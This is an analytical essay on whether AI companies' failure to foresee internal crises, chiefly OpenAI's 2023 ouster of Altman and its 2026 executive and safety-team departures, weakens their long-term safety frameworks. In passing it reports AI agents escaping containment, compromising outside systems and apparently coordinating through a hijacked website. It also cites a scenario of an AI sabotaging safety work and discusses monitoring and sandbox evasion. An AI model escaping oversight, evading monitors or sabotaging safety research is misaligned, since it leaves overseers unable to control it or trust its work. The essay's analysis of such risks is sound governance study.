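# Can organizations that fail to foresee their own internal crises manage long-term risk? The case of AI companies

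## What does the question mean, and what arguments lie behind it?

Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most of them publish rules for dangers their models might pose in later years, and several have gone through sudden crises in their leadership or safety teams. The question is whether failing to foresee these crises should lower confidence in the companies' rules and in their ability to manage risks that may take years or decades to unfold.

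The contrast between internal crises and long-term planning is sharpest at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which surprised most of the staff. He returned to the job within days. In April 2025 the company published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets rules for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Some of the rules concern models that the company did not yet have, such as one that could fully automate AI research.

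### The companies and their safety frameworks

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count an AI system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. A frontier developer trains such a system from scratch or substantially extends one, so a firm that only builds products on someone else's model does not count. As of December 2026, frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and very probably Meta, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and the leading Chinese developers. The public record of safety promises and upheaval is fullest for OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021.

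A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its models and responding when they reach dangerous levels of capability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The frameworks began as voluntary, but California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and implement one, according to the summary reproduced by CalMatters. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) adds that they must update it every year.

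OpenAI's version commits the company to running automated tests on every model that might cross a danger threshold in biology and chemistry, in hacking, or in AI research itself. A "High" model would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI may not release it without adequate safeguards. A "Critical" model would open a new kind of route. It needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified which safeguards would suffice. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The same executive appoints the group's members for one-year terms and provides the resources for the whole scheme.

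Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides the authority a little differently. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, jointly decide whether each risk assessment is adequate. The officer also monitors whether the work gets enough resources. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". The July 2026 text is the policy's ninth version since 2023 and the fifth of 2026.

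Resources can cost a lot of money. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring the company's models takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored activity uses. Someone has to keep approving that spending through every change of budget and executive.

### Terms

An internal crisis is a sudden break in an organization's leadership, ownership, staffing or authority that starts inside it. The events of November 2023 at OpenAI clearly qualify. The summer of 2026 is harder to classify, because a rush of unplanned exits could be a crisis but a planned reorganization is not, however many people leave. In July, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 counted at least 11 senior departures since April, three of which became public in a single week (*OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路*, 2026). *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії* (Сизов,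 2026) attributes some of the exits to ill health and others to a reorganization around revenue. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

A long-horizon risk is a possible harm that people can prevent only by keeping commitments for years or longer, often with little feedback along the way. In one example from Anthropic's policy, an AI system working inside an AI company sabotages that work in a way that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. If the company let its monitoring lapse, nothing would visibly go wrong for a long time.

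The date can still come early. OpenAI wrote its rule for Critical hacking ability in April 2025 and first used it less than seventeen months later. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that level in a coming model, Astra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed it on 1 September.

An organization can have foresight, reliability or stability without the other two, though people tend to group them together when they call a company "well-run". Foresight is the ability to anticipate an event early enough to act on it. Reliability is the ability to do hazardous work safely, repeatedly and under varying conditions. Stability is continuity of leaders, staff, ownership and authority.

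OpenAI may have foreseen at least one hazard without preventing it. Its 2025 framework included a warning that models with strong hacking skills might get past sandboxes (sealed environments for running untrusted code) and monitoring. Something close to that happened in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation broke out of containment and compromised live systems outside the company. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the AI platform involved, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts it from the company's own report. The executive exits happened that same summer.

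The flight deck of an aircraft carrier is a common example in research on high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Carriers manage this even though crews turn over constantly and nobody on deck can predict which landing will go wrong.

Boeing was stable before the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. It had five decades of experience with the 737 and a long, mostly successful relationship with its regulator. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing still let a flight-control system depend on a single sensor, and trust between the company and its regulator replaced independent checking.

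### The evidence argument

The evidence argument treats a missed internal crisis as a sign of poor foresight in general. It has four premises:

1. The company did not foresee an internal crisis.
2. The crisis was foreseeable: people inside had enough information, early enough, to see it coming.
3. Missing it is a sign of poor foresight in general, and not just of blindness about the company's own leaders.
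4. Managing long-horizon risk depends on foresight.

If all four hold, the company is more likely to misjudge long-horizon risks than it would otherwise seem.

It can be hard to say whether a company foresaw a crisis, because a company is many people who may have expected different things. A board that plans a dismissal expects the dismissal itself but may not foresee how staff and investors will react. Minutes, private messages and sworn testimony could establish who expected what. A contingency plan dated before the event would be strong evidence against the premise that the company failed to foresee the crisis.

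Showing that a crisis was foreseeable requires warnings from before it happened, such as written complaints or an outsider's dated prediction. The premise that it was foreseeable fails if the signs are recognizable only in hindsight, or if other companies showed the same signs and had no crisis.

The argument depends mostly on inferring poor foresight in general from one missed crisis. A missed crisis supports that inference only to the extent that companies with poor foresight miss such crises more often than companies with good foresight do. If nearly all companies miss them, missing one is weak evidence. The best support would be a comparison of many organizations showing that those that missed their own crises also made worse forecasts about their technology. The inference fails if companies overlook leadership problems for reasons, such as fear of raising the subject with the people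 concerned, that don't affect how they test their models.

Barkett and colleagues come closest in print to proposing a common cause for missing internal crises and missing long-term risks, although they argue from past technological disasters, not boardroom crises. They borrow Turner's phrase "failures of foresight" for the warning signs that organizations overlook before large disasters. They argue that hierarchy and the division of labour keep safety information from the people with authority to act on it, and that the frontier labs, as "adolescent institutions", are especially exposed. If the same barriers also kept news of a coming crisis from the board, both failures would have the same cause, but evidence of that would have to come from inside the companies.

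Managing long-term risk may require less foresight than it seems, because a safety framework is partly designed to work without it. OpenAI's staff had to run tests and act on the results, without having to forecast when a model would reach Critical. In August 2026, the company issued a public warning after a few days of test results. Over the same weeks, it reported a two-week pause in one type of training and kept its largest planned run on hold. If such detection and response work dependably, the case for requiring foresight is weaker. However, someone still had to choose which dangers to test for. OpenAI also reserves its closest tracking for harms that people would feel at once or could not remedy, and a quick recovery does little to help with those.

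### The disruption argument

The disruption argument makes no claim about anyone's powers of prediction. It would apply just as well to a company that saw its crisis coming for months. Its premises are these:

1. Internal crises are likely during the years in which a company's safety commitments have to hold.
2. The commitments depend on people, authority or resources that a crisis can remove.
3. The company does not replace in time what it has lost.
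4. The gap raises the risk.

To estimate how likely such crises are, we have to count them across all the frontier companies, not only the one that makes the news. The count will depend heavily on whether we include ordinary executive turnover.

The frameworks are the natural place to start looking for dependence on particular people. At OpenAI the chief executive appoints the advisers, makes the decision and funds the work, so a fight over that post affects every part of the scheme. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for complying with Californian and European law, lists the head of safety systems as one of the few officials who may propose changes to it. By mid-July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's safety head, was leaving, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Less than a month later, the company had to seriously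 consider its Critical rule for the first time. A vacancy doesn't prove dependence, though, and deputies who know the work, written procedures and automated tests would all count against this premise.

If a company fails to replace what it lost in a crisis, the failure should show up when we compare the tests it ran, the safety staff it employed and the computing power it allotted before and after. Published schedules also help outsiders check. If Anthropic went through an upheaval and still published its next Risk Report on time and in full, that would count against the premise, while a missed report would count for it. Anthropic also keeps a public archive of its past roadmap goals, so outsiders can see which ones it dropped.

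Comparing a company's commitments before and after a crisis can still mislead, because companies also change their commitments without one. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 the company replaced that with a shorter list of things it would do alone and a longer list of recommendations for the whole industry. Its stated reason was competition rather than an internal crisis. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice. Before researchers attribute a weakened commitment to a crisis, they need to compare the company with one that had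 no crisis.

The hardest premise to test is that a gap raises the risk, because the harms in question have not happened. The closest substitutes for direct evidence would be a skipped evaluation, a model released despite unanswered objections, or an accident that investigators traced to an empty post. A gap may do no harm if it falls in a quiet period, when no new model is near a threshold.

### Foreseeable, survivable, and what happened to the commitments

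Any internal crisis raises three separate questions: whether it was foreseeable, whether the company could survive it as a business, and whether the company's safety commitments held. Foreseeability matters to the evidence argument but hardly at all to the disruption argument. Neither argument denies that OpenAI survived as a business, since it remained at the frontier after 2023 and, as Сизов notes, disclosed in June 2026 a confidential filing for a stock-market listing. But a company can emerge from a crisis richer and larger with its safety commitments broken, or fail commercially while its staff honour them to the end.

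The disruption argument depends on whether the commitments survived. Scholars of long-lived hazards call the faithful keeping of commitments through changes of staff, leaders and circumstances "institutional constancy". Judging it requires checking each promise, and the wording is often open to dispute. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after concluding that Astra might have reached that level, the company still described the update as future work. OpenAI had stated an expectation, which is weaker than a promise, and although the delay followed a summer of departures, they did not necessarily cause it.

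## Could anyone have foreseen OpenAI's crisis of November 2023?

Altman apparently did not expect OpenAI's board to dismiss him in November 2023. The directors who dismissed him seem not to have expected hundreds of employees to threaten to leave.

Much of the evidence is sworn testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded the company and left in 2018, sued it in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Lawyers took depositions (testimony recorded before a trial) from most of the main participants in 2025, and a jury heard the case in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. The witnesses were recalling events from about two years earlier or more, and some had money or a reputation at stake.

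### The board's power to dismiss Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it restructured to raise capital, and the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI's (2023) announcement on the day of the removal describes the parent, OpenAI, Inc., as the governing body for all of OpenAI's activities. The parent was a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. Most of its directors were independent, and those directors held no equity in OpenAI.

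A nonprofit has no owners, so its directors answer to its mission. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important duties. He said it is appropriate for the board to dismiss a chief executive if it decides that person is not advancing the mission.

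OpenAI's board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and chaired the board; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a security research centre at Georgetown University. The other four could outvote Altman and Brockman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat.

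### From removal to return

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They announced the decision on Friday, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that they expected a "seamless transition". They also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would keep his job at the company. He resigned the same day, and three more people soon left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research (SiliconANGLE, 2023, *AI coup*).

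In its first public statement, quoted by O'Brien (2023), Microsoft promised continued support for "Mira and their team". By Saturday, according to California Insider, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company that could hire the people leaving OpenAI.

The directors also talked to Anthropic that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know whether Toner or Anthropic started the talks. He remembered a call with Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei, and said he was very unhappy about the idea but the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner testified that making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI also came up. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports that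 she thought it worth considering among a set of difficult options.

Meanwhile, Murati moved to rehire Altman. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and said it stood by its decision. In private messages that night, Altman and Murati gave conflicting accounts of how firm the directors had been. Altman wrote that the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back, and Murati replied that they wanted a new chief executive in place that night.

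More than 750 employees then signed a letter to the board, threatening to quit and join a Microsoft subsidiary that Altman and Brockman would lead. Murati signed first, and by early Monday Sutskever had also signed, opposing a decision he had helped make four days before. Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman.

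Altman formally returned on 29 November, and Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever would not be on the board. Toner and McCauley also left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, when three more directors joined. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors did not seem to her to have the safety experience of those who had left.

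### What the directors knew and what they missed

The directors had been worried about Altman for a long time. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner attributed the removal to "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. She also said that the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him when he tried to push her off the board in the autumn of 2023 (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened only after several other directors left.

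So the directors had at least some weeks to think about what would follow. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, found that the directors had believed the removal would ease internal management problems and had not anticipated that it would destabilize the company. Sutskever likewise testified that he had not expected the employees to cheer, or to feel strongly either way.

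The directors could have seen several reasons to expect a strong reaction. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reports from the court exhibits that during the crisis Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, estimated that buying out the employees' equity would cost $25 billion, even without Sutskever's shares. The staff stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed, while the independent directors, by design, had no equity. The board also gave Brockman reason to react strongly by removing him as chairman, dismissing his closest colleague and announcing that he would carry on working.

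The directors had a reason not to sound out the staff, since asking even a few senior people could have ended the plan to remove Altman. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct. He sent it only to them, by disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them. The need for secrecy is a weaker explanation for the haste. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

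The scale of the revolt was harder to predict than the revolt itself, because it depended on what others did after Friday. Microsoft's offer gave employees somewhere to go together. Some employees also signed the letter more out of fear for the company than loyalty to Altman. Campbell told the jury that she signed because she expected OpenAI's staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and she thought Microsoft even less likely to be devoted to safety, according to a news report reposted by Sarkari Forms. Sutskever said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. Such fear grows as more people sign, because each new signature makes a collapse look more likely. A careful board could probably have predicted serious unrest and a few important resignations, but perhaps not 750 signatures on the letter.

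A better forecast might not have changed the decision. Sutskever remembered Toner telling the executives, after Altman's removal, that destroying the company would be consistent with its mission. Murati wrote to Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Both reports come from people who had turned against the board by then. If the reports are accurate, at least some directors were ready to accept a much worse outcome than the one they had expected.

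### Altman

Altman had received many complaints. In September 2022 Murati wrote a list of problems with his management, including constant panic and abrupt changes of priority, and apparently shared it with him. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, a former director with close ties to Musk, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern when OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it. Directors later questioned Altman about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and three of them objected when he wanted to make a large campaign contribution to a politician who might rejoin the board.

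He was also in open conflict with the board over its membership. Toner testified that in April 2023 Altman suggested D'Angelo should step down because of a conflict of interest, although D'Angelo's business did not meet the directors' agreed definition of one. The board then deadlocked over new members. Toner and others wanted an AI safety expert, while Altman mostly proposed people with commercial startup experience. In October Toner co-published a paper that rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's. She says that Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board.

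According to California Insider, Altman told the jury that he was not trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the misunderstandings. Murati's testimony supports the directors on this point. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports her saying that he told one person one thing and another the opposite.

Altman could therefore see the conflict, but the plan to remove him was well hidden. Sutskever testified that he had discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman after her paper came out, and that he had at one point supported it. This gave Altman some reason to count Sutskever as an ally on the board, although Sutskever had long been thinking about removing him.

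The claim that Altman failed to foresee his removal is largely an inference. The directors kept their discussions from him and gave him no chance to answer their concerns, so he probably did not know it was coming. But he had tried to move two critics off the board, so he may well have sensed some danger. The directors' own failure of foresight is much better documented, since WilmerHale reached its finding after interviewing dozens of people and reading more than 30,000 documents.

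Altman missed a plan that colleagues were hiding from him, while the directors misjudged the response to a step they controlled and could time as they chose. Theirs looks like the worse failure of foresight, and it fits the evidence argument better. However, three of those four directors left the board within days, so their mistake is fairly weak evidence about the judgement of the people who have run OpenAI since.

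### The staff

Murati knew more than almost anyone else outside the board. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from her, and Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Murati stands by her criticisms but says they were "completely management related". She also testified that the board's process was neither trustworthy nor transparent, and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" without Altman.

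Toner blames Murati for some of what followed. According to Toner, Murati was unwilling to serve unless the board could make its decision look legitimate, and did not see that her own support would make it look legitimate. Murati also never told her team that her conversations with the directors had helped bring about the removal. The two accounts are compatible, because Murati could have supplied evidence against Altman and still thought the board handled the removal badly.

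Ordinary employees had much less information. Campbell had watched the company shift its focus from research toward products. That suggested disagreement about direction, which many growing companies have, but not that the board was about to act.

### Microsoft

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, learned of the removal after it had happened, when someone pulled him out of a meeting to tell him, according to Windows Central. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he testified that he was "pretty surprised" and that a director should have contacted him beforehand.

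Nadella had understood for some time how much Microsoft depended on OpenAI. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He described the investment as a "one-way door", according to GeekWire. Microsoft invested $13 billion over five years in a company whose directors could replace its chief executive without consulting Microsoft. Nadella could have seen that risk from OpenAI's structure alone, without knowing about the quarrel with Altman.

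Microsoft was nevertheless in a strong position once the crisis began, and that position did not depend on having foreseen Altman's removal. It supplied OpenAI's computing power, and according to a filing by Musk's lawyers, its 2023 agreement with OpenAI gave it rights to all of the company's intellectual property short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability. Nadella could credibly tell customers that their services would continue. He wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or taking their team to Google or Musk.

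### What the board had not prepared

The board had chosen Murati as interim chief executive but had no dependable successor to Altman. She switched her support to Altman almost at once, and her replacement, Shear, lasted two days. The search for a permanent chief executive was only beginning when the directors announced Altman's removal, and within days they were discussing Anthropic's chief executive as a candidate.

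The directors had also not arranged to explain themselves to anyone. WilmerHale found that they gave key stakeholders no advance notice. Toner confirmed at the trial that they had sought no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers. According to McCauley, the directors soon heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". The board needed Murati to make its case inside the company, but by then she was not doing so.

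The stated reason was also too vague to persuade people who had not followed the dispute. In its announcement, the board accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no examples. Nadella said he could not get specifics from the directors even in conversation. He called it "amateur city" and suspected that jealousy had played a part.

The directors may have found it hard to say more because they had done little to check their evidence. In their announcement they described a "deliberative review process", but WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timeline and without a full inquiry. They did not consult the personnel files on Altman and Brockman. Sutskever's memo named several people who could have confirmed or corrected its claims. When lawyers asked why he had not spoken to these people, he said it had not occurred to him, and that he had since learned how important first-hand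 knowledge is.

### Did safety concerns cause the removal?

In December 2023, Taylor and Summers, the two newcomers to the board, chose the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal. According to the summary that OpenAI published the following March, the removal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

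McCauley's deposition complicates this. Musk's lawsuit brought out six incidents that she agreed had contributed to the decision, and four of them involved safety:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding a safety expert to the board.
- He said that the joint safety board, a panel that reviewed new releases, had approved three enhancements to the GPT-4 model.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without that panel's review.
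- He said that the legal department had told him another model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the review.

The other two were his failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release and his claim that McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

These are the directors' allegations, and at least one is weakly supported. The claim about GPT-4 Turbo reached the board through screenshots. Sutskever, who had included it in his memo, admitted under oath that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review; he had believed what Murati told him.

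The review and McCauley can both be right, because directors who do not believe any particular product is dangerous can still lose trust in a chief executive for misleading them about safety checks. On that reading, the summary is accurate about product safety but omits that several of the disputed statements were about the company's safety procedures. That matters for long-term risk because a board that cannot trust what it is told about safety reviews cannot tell whether the company is keeping its commitments.

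People disagree about how much to trust the review. McCauley doubted Taylor's independence because Taylor had many connections to Altman, who had earlier proposed him as a director. Zilis testified that, in her view, the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever, however, had no reason to question the independence of Taylor or Summers. OpenAI never published a full report, and The New Yorker reported that there may never have been a written one, according to a column carried by Advisor Perspectives. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of McCauley's six incidents WilmerHale examined or what it concluded about them.

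## What has happened to safety work when AI companies were shaken?

Four months before its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, OpenAI made its best-known safety promise, pledging a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever, who led that research with one colleague, voted to remove Altman and lost his influence when Altman came back. The pledge had a date, a figure and a named leader, so outsiders can follow it through the crisis more easily than most safety commitments.

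### The Superalignment promise

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend). The team had four years to find out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Its plan needed a lot of computing power, because the researchers wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and then run it on a vast scale. They would use AI systems to help people judge work too difficult to check unaided. They would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to check whether their tests caught it.

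OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, but gave no yearly schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team who said the team never learned how to count the 20%. The promise could have meant an equal share each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and nearly everything in the fourth.

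The announcement also did not specify which teams would receive the computing power. OpenAI called the new team its main research bet on the problem but expected many teams to contribute. In 2024 OpenAI told US senators that it was still keeping the pledge and that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. The original wording was narrower and dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligence.

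About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn that the team never received close to the promised 20%. Its computing power came out of the ordinary company budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter, so a four-year promise depended on managers renewing it each time. When the team asked for extra capacity between budgets, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an anonymous summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, puts the team's real share at between 1% and 2%, often on the oldest hardware. The summary is weak evidence for an exact figure, but it fits what Kahn's sources described.

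Five of those sources said the shortage got worse after the November crisis. Another disputed this and said the team had lacked computing power from the beginning. Both accounts could be right if the team started with too little and then got less.

Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's rehiring, although he remained an employee until May 2024. Leike stayed on as co-leader, but according to Kahn's sources, nobody on the team but Sutskever had enough political capital to win arguments about computing power. The team had therefore lost its advocate, as the disruption argument predicts.

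Within about a week in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI, and the company told the roughly 25 remaining team members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Leike wrote that the team had struggled for months to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". At least six other safety researchers had left OpenAI in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had gradually lost trust in the leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly.

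These resignations complicate the disruption argument. Leike left partly because the commitment had already suffered, so treating departures as a cause of weaker safety work means counting some of its effects as causes.

Altman and Brockman described the change as one of method, saying OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work about making later ones safe. The company could have reached that judgement without any crisis, and the large amount of computing power it was using to monitor its own models by 2026 gives their explanation some support. But monitoring current models does not replace research on how to control much smarter ones, and OpenAI said in 2023 that it did not know how to control them.

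Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their equity. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company claw back vested equity if they criticized it. Altman said he had not known about the provision and promised to fix it. Employees who left before mid-2024 may therefore have omitted their real reasons from their public statements.

OpenAI interprets its pledge as giving it until July 2027 to supply the promised computing power. That has probably become easier, because the amount is based only on what the company had secured by July 2023, and it has secured far more since. OpenAI could still technically keep the promise, even though the team at the centre of it lasted ten months. OpenAI has not published the team's quarterly allocations before and after November 2023, which would show how much of the shortage came from the crisis.

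### Later safety teams at OpenAI

OpenAI kept reorganizing its safety work after May 2024, mostly when no crisis was visible. That July, it removed Aleksander Mądry as head of its Preparedness team without announcing the change. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former senior employee calls the removal particularly alarming because Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. When Fortune (2024) reported on that year's departures, a spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

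Miles Brundage, who led work on the world's readiness for AGI, also left OpenAI in October 2024. He cited limits on what he could publish as one reason, and the company dissolved his team. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had taken over Preparedness, left that post in April 2025, again without a public announcement. OpenAI said that several teams now shared the work and that the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group rotated every year to balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

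In September 2024, OpenAI created a "mission alignment" team to promote its stated aim that AGI should benefit everyone. The team lasted less than a year and a half. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The same month, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness.

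In about two years, responsibility for catastrophic-risk assessment at OpenAI passed from one head to another, then to several teams, then back to a single head. The company mostly reassigned the people involved, which preserved at least some of their knowledge. But a new leader needs time to learn the job, and each change made it harder for outsiders to know whom to hold responsible.

### The summer of 2026

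In early July 2026 Johannes Heidecke told OpenAI staff that he was leaving after two years as head of safety systems. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) reports that his departure followed a reorganization meant to integrate the safety and research teams, so it did not cause the reorganization. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, previously head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her.

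Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained in a memo that OpenAI made the change because it was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. In a public statement, he added that integration would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, points out that OpenAI had already put safety under a research lead once in the previous two years.

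The merger may well give safety staff better information and more influence early in a project. It also means the executive who hears their objections is responsible for research progress. Outsiders cannot tell from reporting lines alone which effect is stronger, and the published accounts of the memo include no budget figures that would help.

Outsiders had little notice of these changes. On 9 July, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July. By mid-August, the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy had also left or said they would, as had Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams.

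Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the changes to Brockman's strategy of rebuilding the leadership to catch up with Anthropic in sales to businesses. One of its sources called the exits a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. If this account is right, much of what happened that summer was a planned reorganization, not an internal crisis. However, Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing the alignment of OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganization at the time, so the changes may have disrupted safety work even if they were planned.

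The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team is limited. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), both sides agree that separate senior researchers now lead the work on biological and hacking risks. OpenAI says they all report to Jain. Nobody seems to have lost a job, although Scandinaro moved to narrower work on self-improving AI after about five months in charge.

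TNW makes a case both for embedding safety experts with engineers and for keeping a central safety team. Embedded experts see problems sooner, while warnings sent to a central team can be filed and ignored. But a named team had been responsible for judging when a model was too dangerous, and regulators and staff could hold it to account. OpenAI says the overall view of safety now sits with Jain, who took her post on an interim basis in July.

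The most serious safety failure of that period began before the July exits. TNW reports that OpenAI's agents had been escaping their test environment for months before anyone caught them. A letter to the company from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites researchers who believe OpenAI knew by June about a hijacked German website that its agents had apparently used to coordinate. The July and August departures cannot have caused a monitoring failure that was already under way. Earlier reshuffles might have contributed, but nobody has produced evidence that they did.

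### Three dismissals in October

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, had resigned days before the company confirmed the dismissals. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said the three had broken its protocols. OpenAI later called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

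The researchers disagree. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to it was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, so that people can still follow what the systems are doing and why. The researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

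OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who leak secrets, including secrets that would help an attacker. But the dismissals could harm safety work even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Staff who see a colleague lose his job over his dealings with an outside evaluator may tell the next evaluator less. The three said they feared the dismissals would weaken the company's culture of open disagreement.

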